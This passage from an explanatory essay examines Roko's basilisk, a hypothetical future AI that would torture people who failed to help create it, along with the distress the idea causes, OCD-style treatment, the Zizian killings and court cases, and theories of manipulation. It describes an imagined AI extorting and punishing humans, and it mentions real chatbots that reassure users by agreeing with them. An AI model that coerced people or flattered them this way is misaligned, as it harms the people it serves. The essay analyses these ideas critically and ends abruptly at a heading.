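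The figure of 5 per cent is a judgement, though. Insurers can calculate the risk of fire from records of past fires, but there are no records of past superintelligences. Anyone could attach the same figure to the basilisk, so the figure needs reasons behind it. Researchers can test whether existing AI systems deceive people or resist correction, and can revise their estimates up or down based on the results. No experiment of this kind bears on whether a future AI will punish the donors of 2010. So the warnings have better support than the basilisk, but much less than an insurer's estimate of fire risk. A critic who thinks the figure is far too high is disputing the evidence, which is a different objection from calling the argument Pascalian.

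The charge has more force against some appeals for money or effort. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) describes a mugger in a pub who wants a free pint. He claims no magic powers and relies on plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it. Someone who argues that the future is so vast that the probability hardly matters is reasoning the same way, even if the danger they describe is real.

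A small individual contribution doesn't by itself make an appeal Pascalian. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry compares work on existential risk to voting, where one vote is very unlikely to decide the result but many votes together do. Suppose a billion-dollar research programme would lower the risk of everyone's death by one percentage point, and each dollar contributes equally. A donor who gives $1,000 lowers the risk by one in 100 million, which saves 80 lives on average. She saves nobody if the programme doesn't work, so she should ask for evidence that it does.

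## Do these arguments make people ill, and what helps those they frighten?

Roko made the first report that the basilisk had distressed anyone. He wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had worried about this kind of punishment "to the point of having terrible nightmares", but he gave no other details. The nightmares came before the post, so reading it can't have caused them, though the idea behind it may have.

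### What the record shows

Yudkowsky made a broader claim when he deleted the post. According to RationalWiki, he wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", but he didn't say how many or what the damage was. In 2014 the online magazine Slate reported him as saying that Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown". *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post of July 2026, still reproduces a passage that relies on that version. Yudkowsky didn't mention a breakdown in either his angry comment under the post or his deletion notice. The story grew from one anonymous person with nightmares to several unnamed people near collapse.

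Roko returned to the forum a few months later and wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas", because he might have brought harm on himself. He put the probability at something like one in 500, which he didn't consider very small. But he was also writing after Yudkowsky had publicly called him an idiot, and his regret doesn't show that he was ill. In 2020 he said that the objection about rival gods defeats the basilisk too.

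Better evidence comes from people who have dealt directly with frightened readers. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help. The editors are hostile to LessWrong and might have exaggerated, but LessWrong's own moderators, who have no reason to make the forum look dangerous, describe the same kind of reader. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, by one of the moderators, says that about once a month a new user arrives worried about the basilisk or something similar. One commenter there had been thinking about such threats for ten months. These people clearly exist, though a dozen new posters a year is a small number, and nobody can count those who worry without posting.

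Gwern Branwen, a writer and long-standing LessWrong user, remarked that only a few users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected when they didn't know any such people. Later accounts also dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated or inconsequential. These accounts may be right about the forum as a whole, but that is no comfort to the person who writes to the moderators each month.

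The best figures come from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, which asked readers of the forum and related blogs several questions about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered whether they had ever felt anxious about it, even for a second, 142 (8.8 per cent) said they had. Another 189 (11.8 per cent) said they had, but only because they worried about everything. The survey also asked for the longest time they had ever spent worrying about it.

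| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week or a month | 17 | 1.1% |
| Longer | 8 | 0.5% |

Of the 804 people who had worried, 88 per cent had never done so for more than about an hour. Twenty-five people, or 1.6 per cent of everyone who answered, had worried for a week or more, and four of them chose "years". A friend of Slate's columnist had called belief in the basilisk a "referendum on autism". In the survey, autistic people were more likely to have felt anxious about it, but the increase was much larger for people with anxiety disorders and especially obsessive-compulsive disorder.

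These figures describe people who chose to fill in a long questionnaire for a community they still belonged to. Anyone who had left the forum out of fear would not have seen it. Some answers were also careless, since eight of the 75 people who called Roko's argument correct had already said they didn't know what it was. The survey suggests that most readers who worry soon stop and that a small minority do not, but nobody knows how common lasting distress is among everyone who has heard of the basilisk.

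There appear to be no clinical studies or published case reports of patients frightened by the basilisk. The nearest case involving technology is in *Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, where Ishikawa (2024) describes treating a patient with an intense fear of using the Internet. Near a computer, the patient had intrusive urges to send people death threats. The patient avoided going online and kept checking that connected devices were off. The fear was of the patient's own actions and did not involve AI, but the case shows that a long-known disorder can centre on a new technology.

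### How an idea can frighten someone who rejects it

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have obsessions, which are unwanted thoughts that keep returning, and compulsions, which are things they do to relieve the anxiety. A compulsion can be invisible, such as going over an argument in one's head. Unwanted thoughts are not in themselves a sign of illness. In a 2014 study of 777 students in 13 countries, the psychologist Adam Radomsky and colleagues found that about 94 per cent had experienced at least one in the previous three months.

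An essay in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, by a writer with OCD, describes how people with the disorder can get stuck on a disturbing thought. Many people have wondered what would happen if they opened the car door in the middle of a roundabout, and they dismiss the thought as nonsense. Someone with OCD may conclude from the same thought that they are a danger to others. They argue with it, confess it, or ask friends whether they are evil. The relief doesn't last, so they repeat the process.

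Many people with OCD recognise that what they fear is probably or definitely untrue, which psychiatrists call good insight. Someone can know their hands are clean and still wash them for the tenth time. So it is neither mysterious nor stupid for a reader to think the basilisk is silly and still be unable to sleep.

The psychologist Stanley Rachman and his colleagues described two forms of thought-action fusion: feeling that thinking about an event makes it more likely, and feeling that thinking of something bad is almost as wrong as doing it. The basilisk is unusual because the first belief is part of the argument itself, and Yudkowsky's warning not to think about such AIs in detail seemed to confirm it. Anyone already inclined to feel that thoughts are dangerous would find support for that feeling in the argument. The commenter who had worried for ten months mainly feared having already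 thought about the basilisk in too much detail.

In a 1996 experiment, Rachman and colleagues asked people prone to thought-action fusion to write that they hoped a friend or relative would be in a car accident. This made them anxious, and most felt an urge to cancel what they had written. Some did so straight away, for instance by crossing it out, while others had to wait. After about twenty minutes, those who had to wait had calmed down roughly as much as those who had cancelled the sentence. A person who always cancels the thought never learns that the anxiety would have passed anyway.

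Trying to push the thought away can also make it come back more often. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues asked students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell each time they did. On average, the students thought of the bear more than once a minute. When they were then told to think of it for five minutes, they did so more often than students who had been free to think of it from the start, which psychologists call the rebound effect. In a second experiment, the rebound was weaker among students told to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind.

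A 2001 review of 28 controlled studies by Jonathan Abramowitz and colleagues found a small to moderate rebound in unwanted thoughts after people stopped suppressing them, but no sign that the thoughts were more frequent than usual during suppression. A 2020 review also found the rebound. However, in 2023 Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson trained 120 adults in 16 countries for three days to block thoughts of specific events. Those who practised on their own fears found them less vivid afterwards, and their mental health improved.

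So trying not to think about something isn't always a mistake, and a modest rebound can't explain months of torment. How the person interprets the thought's return probably matters more. A student who can't stop thinking of a white bear isn't troubled by it, but a reader who believes that every thought about the AI adds to the danger has a reason to watch for the next one, and watching for it means thinking about the AI again.

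### The nearest studied case

Fear of hell is much older than fear of the basilisk, and psychologists have studied it. It is common in scrupulosity, a form of OCD centred on fear of sin, guilt or moral failure. The Penn Inventory of Scrupulosity, a questionnaire that Abramowitz and colleagues published in 2002, separately measures fear of having sinned and fear of punishment by God. Roko's argument can prompt both kinds of fear, and he wrote it for altruists who already struggled with guilt.

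The compulsions are similar too. Just as a scrupulous believer may confess the same sin repeatedly, unsure whether the last confession was complete, a frightened reader may keep returning to the same refutation, unsure whether they understood it. RationalWiki reports that some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that no AI could reconstruct them. As with confession, nobody attempting this could be certain of having finished.

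Some people who are well also fear hell. Azim Shariff and Lara Aknin found in 2014 that belief in hell was associated with lower happiness and life satisfaction, both between countries and between individuals. In their experiment, people who had just written about hell felt worse than those who had written about something else. In 2018 Stephen Cranney and colleagues developed a scale to measure "hell anxiety" and argued that this fear is not pathological. Anyone who believes in hell and thinks they may go there can be expected to feel some fear.

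If someone is afraid because they find the basilisk convincing, a good counterargument may end the fear by changing their mind. Counterarguments can't work this way for people who already disbelieve the basilisk and are still afraid.

People frightened by Roko's post often have less support than believers frightened of hell, who usually have a priest and a congregation who know what hell is. Their friends often have never heard of the basilisk or laugh at it. One person who could not sleep some nights because of it asked LessWrong for help from a new account, expecting ridicule if they used their usual name. Most of the replies were serious and kind.

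### When the danger may be real

Many more people are anxious about AI than about the basilisk, mostly for ordinary reasons. Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, surveyed 3,270 adults in January 2025, with quotas to match the German population by sex, age and federal state. The average score was 69.6 on a 21-question scale that runs from 21 to 147, or 3.3 per question, a little below the midpoint of 4. Scores varied widely and were highest among women, older people, people with less education, and those who were retired, divorced or widowed.

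The scale is a poor measure of fear of superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a 2026 review of studies that used it, lists its four parts: learning to use AI, losing one's job, people's ignorance of how AI works, and finding AI frightening in itself. None concerns punishment by a future machine. A retired person who dreads dealing with a bank's chatbot could score high without having heard of LessWrong.

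The clinical research is thin. Anxiety about AI is not an established diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review by a psychiatrist in South Korea, treats it as a reaction to stress that can aggravate existing problems. One of the five kinds it describes is existential anxiety, the fear that AI may threaten human survival. The review also cites a study of 217 Romanian adults in which stress over AI accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in anxiety and about 10 per cent of the variation in depressive symptoms. The study used a general measure of stress over technology. Because it measured people only once, it can't show whether the stress caused the symptoms or the reverse.

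Many researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe, so it would be a mistake to treat the fear of one as a symptom in itself. But a fear with good reasons behind it can still become an illness. Jo asks clinicians to consider whether the fear is out of proportion to the threat, whether it persists, whether the patient can still test it against reality, and how it affects their sleep, work and relationships. Suppose two women both think AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. If one sleeps well while the other reads AI news until four every morning and has stopped seeing her friends, the second needs help, even though her estimate is as reasonable as the first woman's.

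*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, written by a moderator, makes a similar distinction. He thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and that people should take this in, perhaps grieve, and then do whatever seems right. He doesn't recommend this response to acausal threats.

Taking action may ease fears for humanity's future but worsen fear of the basilisk. In a summary of advice on coping with fears for the future, Luisa Rodriguez reports that some survey respondents became less anxious when they began concrete work on the problem. But if someone who fears the basilisk starts working on AI to appease it, the work is a compulsion. It will relieve the fear until they wonder whether they have done enough, a question Roko's post raised for its first readers.

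### When another explanation doesn't help

A clear explanation is a sensible place to start, and for many people hearing it once is enough. Someone who has only heard of the basilisk from a frightening video may not know that Roko meant it as an objection to a particular plan for AI, or that hardly anyone who studies decision theory thinks the argument works.

Others come back with more questions. The moderators used to see frightened users receive a careful explanation and then ask about some special case it hadn't covered. In one long LessWrong exchange, a user asked for a single clear reason not to worry. After many replies, the user listed six reasons, rejected two as wrong and doubted that the others were enough. The objections were intelligent, and some were fair, but a person who needs proof that the chance of punishment is zero can keep asking indefinitely.

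Clinicians call this reassurance-seeking. In OCD it works like any other compulsion, because the relief it brings makes a person more likely to seek reassurance again when the doubt returns. A friend who answers the same question every evening may be helping to prolong the doubt. Jo warns that people who repeatedly search for information about AI to calm themselves can become more anxious, partly because they find more alarming material.

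Chatbots can give reassurance at any hour, however often a user asks the same question. In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) argue that this may undermine the standard treatment for OCD, especially if the chatbot tends to agree with its user. They are proposing how clinicians should think about the problem, and no trial has tested the proposal yet, but it fits what is already known about reassurance from people.

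### Treatment

In exposure and response prevention, the standard psychological treatment, the patient instead faces what sets off the fear, in steps agreed with a therapist, and doesn't perform the compulsion. For someone afraid of the basilisk, an early step might be to read a news story that mentions superintelligence. A later one might be to write "I can't be certain that no AI will ever punish me" and leave it unanswered, without looking up a counterargument, asking a friend for reassurance, deleting old posts or making a donation. With practice, the person finds that the anxiety fades or becomes bearable without these responses.

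Such exercises involve only vaguely imagining a future AI, which falls far short of the detailed knowledge that the threat would need. A therapist can explain this once, at the start, to anyone who worries that thinking about the AI is dangerous. Repeating the explanation before every exercise would turn it into reassurance.

The evidence for this treatment in OCD generally is good. In a trial that Edna Foa and colleagues published in 2005, 122 adults received exposure and response prevention, the drug clomipramine, both together, or a placebo. After twelve weeks, the shares of those starting treatment who were much or very much improved were:

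- Exposure and response prevention: 62 per cent
- Clomipramine: 42 per cent
- Both: 70 per cent
- Placebo: 8 per cent

In 2013 Helen Blair Simpson and colleagues reported a trial of 100 patients who still had symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder while taking an antidepressant. Eighty per cent of those who added exposure and response prevention responded, compared with 23 per cent of those who added the antipsychotic risperidone and 15 per cent of those who added a placebo. Nobody has run such a trial with people who fear the basilisk, but these trials include patients with many different obsessions, and the method doesn't depend on the subject of the fear. Patients do have to do something unpleasant, and some refuse or drop out.

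Acceptance and commitment therapy is an alternative that doesn't require formal exposure exercises. Patients learn to notice a thought without obeying or disputing it. They might rephrase "An AI will torture me" as "I am having the thought that an AI will torture me", then get on with something they care about. In a 2010 trial with 79 adults, Michael Twohig and colleagues found that around half responded to the therapy, compared with fewer than one in five who learned relaxation instead. Twohig later tried it on five adults with scrupulosity, and their compulsions fell from an average of about 25 a day to about 6. That study was small and had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence, but scrupulosity is unusually similar to the fear of Roko's Basilisk.

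Jo recommends acceptance and commitment therapy and ordinary cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety about AI, but acknowledges that few studies have tested any treatment for it. Some of Jo's advice is easy to try at home, such as relying on a few trustworthy sources, limiting the time spent on them, and not searching before bed or when anxiety is high.

### What people on the forums advise

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* advises frightened readers to sleep and eat well, exercise, even if only with a ten-minute walk, and see friends. Its author thinks it's better to talk to a friend in person or by video than by text, because company itself is calming. He also suggests seeing a therapist, or a psychiatrist if the thoughts are persistent and intrusive. He guesses that more than 30 per cent of cases lasting over a month involve depression or anxiety that needs medical attention.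 He says that he doesn't know what works and that he has never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried.

Most of this is sound advice for any anxious person. He also suggests finding something else interesting to think about, which has some support from Wegner's red Volkswagen experiment. His suggestion that sometimes it is best just to try not to think about it suits a passing worry better than an obsession. Someone with thought-action fusion may take that advice as a warning that the thoughts are dangerous, and start checking their mind for forbidden ones.

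He also offers readers who can't stop thinking about the subject a more comforting picture, in which a great many superintelligences deal with one another under shared norms. But a new theory gives an anxious person new details to check. The commenter who had worried for ten months had read about this picture and found that it "makes it a bit more scary".

RationalWiki's section for worried readers is mostly a long refutation, but it ends by suggesting that they spend time with people offline and talk about subjects unrelated to LessWrong. It also says that others have worked through the same fear and calmed down.

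A person should see a doctor or therapist if the fear takes up hours of the day, disturbs their sleep for weeks, or keeps them from work or friends. Anyone who is thinking about suicide should contact a crisis line or emergency services at once. Neither the patient nor the therapist has to understand decision theory. The patient only needs to say something like "I keep having a frightening thought that I know is very unlikely, and I can't stop checking whether it's true," which therapists who treat OCD hear often.

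## What part did these arguments play in groups that came to harm?

Most people who said in the 2016 survey that they had worried about the basilisk got over it within an hour or so. Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer from Alaska, took a similar fear much more seriously. She moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the mid-2010s, hoping to help humanity survive AI, and a small circle formed around her. Investigators have since linked that circle to six violent deaths. Outsiders call its members the Zizians, but the members do not use the name and deny having a leader or even being a group.

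### What LaSota and her friends believed

The group's beliefs went well beyond AI. Its members were vegans who saw eating meat as a grave crime, and most were transgender or non-binary. LaSota taught that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and different values, so that one half may be good and the other evil. No good evidence supports this. She also promoted sleeping with half the brain at a time, which in practice meant going without sleep. After one member died by suicide in 2018, an anonymous critic blamed the practice, and LaSota replied that the member had not done it correctly.

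On her blog, LaSota described a fear much like the basilisk. She had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe. They would do it to demoralise her and so increase the share of possible futures that belonged to them. She wrote that her conscious reasoning had a good decision theory but her gut did not, and that the fear would make her less effective.

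LaSota's AIs reverse Roko's threat by punishing people who try to bring about a good future, rather than those who do too little. Someone who takes both threats seriously has no safe option. LaSota apparently knew the standard answer, that there is no point in threatening someone who would never give in, but it did not calm her.

The group also took from timeless decision theory the idea that one must never give in to a wrong, whatever the consequences of resisting. People who knew its members say they extended this to retaliation, reasoning that enemies will leave you alone if they can foresee that you will strike back no matter what.

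That is very different from refusing blackmail as a policy, because it requires hurting someone rather than just keeping one's money. Like Roko's AI, a person who retaliates can deter only people who predicted that she would retaliate, and a landlord who has never heard of timeless decision theory will not predict it. He also isn't blackmailing his tenants when he tells them to pay or leave, since he would want his rent or his land back even if the warning had no effect on them. So even someone who accepts Yudkowsky's theory has no reason to answer a demand for rent in this way.

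### Six deaths and the cases in court

The landlord was Curtis Lind, who let several of the group live on his land in Vallejo, California, and sued them when they allegedly stopped paying. By his account, a group of people attacked him there on 15 November 2022, stabbing him repeatedly and blinding him in one eye. He shot two of them, and one, Emma Borhanian, died. Prosecutors charged two others with attempting to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian, on the theory that their attack had led him to shoot. In December 2025 a judge suspended the case against one of the two, Suri Dao, over doubts about Dao's fitness to stand trial, according to Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025). The trial is now due to start in January 2027.

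On 31 December 2022, someone shot dead Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Pennsylvania. In June 2026, prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with first-degree murder and conspiracy. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* quotes the district attorney as admitting that "we don't have a smoking gun". He relies on text messages, shell casings from her yard in Vermont that matched those at the scene, and a recording of someone outside the house saying "Mom". He also alleges that she wrote a list of mistakes made in the killings, according to Law & Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down*. Prosecutors don't know who fired the shots or who else took part. Michelle denies murdering her parents. She was still in jail in Maryland when Pennsylvania announced the charges.

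Lind, 82, was due to testify about the 2022 attack when he was stabbed to death outside his property on 17 January 2025. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old computer scientist, alleging that he lay in wait for Lind to stop him from testifying (Open Vallejo, *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty*, 2025). Snyder pleaded not guilty that March. From jail, he dictated a letter addressed to Yudkowsky, saying that he had once been a follower of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky refused to read it, on the grounds that crime should not be rewarded with an audience.

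Three days after Lind's death, the Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car near the Canadian border in Vermont. He and Ophelia Bauckholt, one of the two people in the car, died in the shooting that followed. Prosecutors say the driver, Teresa Youngblut, opened fire on Maland, and they are seeking the death penalty. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty, and the defence disputes the official account of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) describes a hearing that September, the first in more than a year, at which the judge complained about delays in sharing evidence and promised regular hearings.

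Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). Police arrested her in Maryland in February 2025 with two associates, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She will represent herself, according to Fenton (2026) in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. The most recent court news comes from Ngo, a partisan writer openly hostile to the group. Ngo reports in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* that Maryland suspended its own gun case against her in August 2026, and in *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release* that on 24 November the federal judge refused to release her, calling her "a flight risk and a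 danger".

None of the group's criminal cases had gone to trial by February 2026, when seven members were in jail, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. No conviction for any of the deaths has been reported since then.

The clearest motive that prosecutors have put forward is silencing a witness, which is an old motive for murder. LaSota's blog shows that one person in the circle feared torture by future AIs years before the first death, but it does not show that the people now facing murder charges shared that fear or acted on it. The group's ideas about never yielding to an enemy seem a more likely influence than the basilisk, but nobody has yet tested even that claim in court.

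### Breakdowns in Berkeley

LaSota's circle was an extreme offshoot of a larger community. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (previously the Singularity Institute), had a psychotic breakdown in 2017, soon after leaving the institute. She came to believe that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and for several days she barely moved for fear of hurting those around her. In October 2021 she published an account on LessWrong of her time at the institute and around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a sister organisation that ran workshops on clear thinking. She knew of at least three other people in the same social circle who had ended up in psychiatric hospitals.

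Taylor thought the setting had contributed. Her colleagues believed humanity's survival might depend on a few people like them. Secrecy was common, and she wrote that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, because open discussion might bring it sooner. To someone in that position, an ordinary blog post can seem capable of helping to end the world. A person who was already becoming ill might understandably conclude that she was doing enormous harm just by thinking or moving.

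The best-known reply came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read. He objected that Taylor had not mentioned that she and several others who broke down had been close to a former head of the Singularity Institute. This man's circle, he said, encouraged drug use and attempts to break out of normal ways of thinking. Taylor disputed this account. Alexander then spoke to the man, who also disagreed, and added a correction saying that the man might not have been a central figure. They did agree that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the community.

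The two sides disagreed about the cause more than about what had happened. Taylor's account is valuable because she was there and described her own symptoms frankly, but someone who has had a psychotic episode is not especially well placed to know what triggered it. Alexander is a psychiatrist but had not treated these people, and his correction shows how uncertain his explanation was.

The content of a delusion is also a poor guide to its cause. Psychiatrists have long known that delusions reflect the culture around the patient. A devout person may hear the devil, for example, while someone else may blame the secret police. Somebody who falls ill in a community that talks about AI destroying the world will probably have delusions about destroying the world, whether or not such talk made them ill.

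### Attacks on AI companies

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. It cut ties with him, went to the police and warned the AI companies.

The following April, police in San Francisco arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then threatening to burn down the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document about the danger that AI would wipe out humanity. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, condemned the attack and said the man had joined its public chat server but had no role in the organisation.

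If the prosecutors are right, fear of human extinction motivated the attack on Altman's house. That fear has much better support than the basilisk, and nothing in the case depends on a machine that punishes people for the past. The case resembles Roko's post in its moral reasoning, because weighing an act against billions of lives can make almost anything seem excusable. That calculation leaves out that burning one man's house would not stop his company, let alone its rivals, and would discredit everyone else who gives the same warning. The campaign groups were right to distance themselves quickly, though a statement issued after an attack can't do much to help the next frightened young man on a chat server.

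### Why some groups and not others

Anna Salamon, who helped to found CFAR, had misgivings about LaSota early on and tried to keep her off one of its programmes, but a committee overruled her. In 2025 she told NBC News that people in her circle expected AI either to solve every problem or to kill everyone, and that this was already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Her account deserves some weight because it reflects badly on her own organisation. But that expectation is only part of the explanation, because a great many people around CFAR shared it and never joined anything resembling a cult.

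Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, interviewed members of several of its troubled groups for "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", published in the magazine Asterisk in 2025. Brennan argues that Yudkowsky's early essays seemed to promise that anyone could learn to think far better than other people and join the few who would decide humanity's future. The essays could not deliver that, and some of the people they attracted were lonely or unhappy, and open to anybody who claimed to offer what the essays had not. In the groups that went wrong, members tended to live and work together, see few outsiders, and spend enormous amounts of time analysing one another's minds. Groups with a practical job to do were less likely to lose touch with reality, because they found out when they were wrong.

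Brennan also blames the community's willingness to act on strange conclusions. Alexander had written in 2013 about a defence that most people have against this. He had read several crank historians who contradicted each other, and found each one convincing. He concluded that someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a field is usually wise to ignore them and go on as before. People on LessWrong tended to admire the opposite habit of taking ideas seriously. This habit has done some good. For instance, some people give a tenth of their income to buy malaria nets because they couldn't fault the argument for doing so. But a person who feels obliged to act on every argument she can't refute will eventually act on a bad one.

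By that stage the people around LaSota had few people outside the group to talk to. They lived on boats, including an old tugboat, and then in trailers and box trucks. CFAR had stopped inviting LaSota to its events, and in 2019 she and three others were arrested after protesting outside one of its retreats, some in robes and masks. Bauckholt had cut off her friends by late 2023. A person who says that a landlord's lawsuit calls for a fight to the end would soon hear objections in an ordinary job, but might hear none if their only company shares the premise.

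Drugs and earlier illness could have had similar effects on their own. The Maryland charges against LaSota, Zajko and Blank, on which no court has ruled, included possession of LSD, which can trigger psychosis in people prone to it. Schizophrenia and similar disorders also tend to begin between the late teens and the early thirties, the age at which many people moved to Berkeley to work on AI, so some of them would have become ill wherever they lived.

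### What comparison would settle it

To judge whether the ideas cause harm, we need to know whether harm is more common among people who met them than among similar people who did not. The ideas could be harmful even though many people met them and were fine. The 2016 survey alone reached far more such people than ever belonged to LaSota's circle, which had perhaps a dozen members. Similarly, most smokers never get lung cancer, but smoking still causes most cases of it.

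The number of breakdowns can be roughly compared with the rate in the general population. A 2019 review of studies from many countries, by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues, put the rate of new psychotic disorders at about 27 per 100,000 people a year. If the Berkeley community had 1,000 members, about 0.8 new cases would be expected over three years. Taylor counted at least four people in hospital, including herself, but this apparently large excess is uncertain. The expected number would be higher for a group made up mostly of young adults, not everyone in a psychiatric hospital has a new psychosis, and nobody knows whether the community had 300 members or 3,000. People also noticed the cluster first and decided whom to count afterwards, which makes almost any cluster look remarkable.

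Even a genuine excess would not show which part of life in Berkeley was to blame. No study has made the comparison needed to find out, which is between people who had the same beliefs about AI but lived differently, such as LessWrong readers with ordinary jobs in other cities, and people who lived in the same closed and intense way but believed something else. Ideally, such a study would also have records of their mental health from before they came across the ideas, because people who are already in trouble may be more drawn to them.

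Two other groups offer rough comparisons. Leverage Research, also in the Bay Area, focused more on psychology than on AI. Zoe Curzi, a former member, wrote in 2021 that she had left with lasting distress, and that colleagues had come to fear one another's harmful mental influence, with some speaking of demons. Her essay, which prompted Taylor to write her own, suggests that long, inward-looking work in a closed group can do harm with no basilisk involved. Newspapers have also compared the Zizians to Charles Manson's followers, who committed several murders in 1969. Manson's followers had never heard of superintelligence, but they believed a prophecy of a coming race war. So a group can turn to murder without any theory about AI, though the Manson case doesn't show whether it could do so without believing in an approaching catastrophe.

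The ideas may also be harmful only under certain conditions. For example, a belief in future punishment may be harmless to people with friends and jobs but dangerous in a group that has cut itself off. If so, a survey of everyone who had heard of the basilisk would find almost no effect, because so few of them live in such groups. This seems the most plausible explanation for what happened in LaSota's circle, but the evidence comes from a handful of people and depends on facts that the trials have yet to establish.

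### The basilisk as religion

Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, reads the basilisk as an example of implicit religion in "Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?", an article in the journal Implicit Religion. The journal is named after an idea of the scholar Edward Bailey, who thought that secular life is full of commitments that work much as religious ones do, and described them as "intensive concerns with extensive effects". In the story, a being of almost unlimited power will one day judge the living and perhaps the dead. It will know who had heard the message and what they gave, and there is a paradise for some and a hell for others. Most of the people who passed the story on were atheists who prided themselves on having left religion behind.

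We can use decision theory to work out whether the AI would have a reason to punish anyone, but not to explain why millions of people who have never heard of Newcomb's problem know the story, or why retellings drop the lottery ticket and the many-worlds interpretation but always keep the torture. If the basilisk is a story about judgement, we would expect retellings to keep the parts that people already recognise. This reading also fits the guilt that Roko's first readers felt about money. They were asking whether they had given enough, as religious believers did long before anyone thought of precommitment.

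It suits LaSota's circle even better. The idea that the brain has good and evil halves has no role in a theory of choice, but it might have one in a religion. Moise reports that in October 2026 LaSota's lawyer told the court that LaSota needed vegan food partly for religious reasons, so in this case the religion may be explicit.

The weakness of Singler's approach is that implicit religion is a very wide category. Bailey himself applied it to life in an English pub. The label also doesn't settle whether a group's claims are true, since a warning about a real disaster can also have a prophet and a few followers who prepare for it.

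## When does an argument about future AI become manipulation?

People can make the same argument about future AI sincerely or for their own gain, just as they can preach the same sermon about hell to save people or to raise money. People who warn about AI and people who sell it regularly accuse each other of manipulation, which roughly means bypassing a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons they can check. Philosophers generally place manipulation somewhere between honest persuasion and force, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

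### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces manipulation with an example in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. He could now nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, or play on her fears until she changes her mind. All of these look like manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

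Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine, because viewers would buy a drink without considering whether they wanted it. An argument can't work like that, since people have to think about it before it can move them. A looser definition counts any hidden influence as manipulation, but nagging and guilt trips can be manipulative even though they are usually obvious. Counting every influence other than a reason as manipulation is too broad. A photograph of a smoker's lungs may frighten somebody who already knows the facts, but few people would call it manipulative.

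Others treat manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, a fear out of proportion to the danger, or an excessive interest in something that hardly matters. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account. It fits arguments well, because a speaker can pass off a bad reason as a good one. But philosophers disagree about whether the reason has to be bad in fact or only in the speaker's opinion. If the speaker's opinion is what counts, someone who sincerely gives a bad argument is mistaken and has not manipulated anybody.

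Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are careless about whether their influence shows people any reason to do what the manipulator wants. On his account, a campaigner could believe every word she says and still manipulate her audience, if she chose the most frightening version of her argument because it works and didn't care whether it helped anyone understand the danger.

Manipulation can also be a kind of pressure that falls short of coercion. Suppose a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms with him, although she isn't convinced that she needs it. He hasn't deceived her. Several philosophers count both trickery and pressure as manipulation. This view covers most of Irving's methods but doesn't explain why we use one word for both.

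Manipulation is not always wrong on balance. Most people would forgive an interrogator who tricked a terrorist into revealing where a bomb was. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may see herself in the same position, but the interrogator knows there is a bomb. The public still has to judge whether AI is that dangerous, and a campaigner who misleads people makes them worse at judging it.

### Three arguments compared

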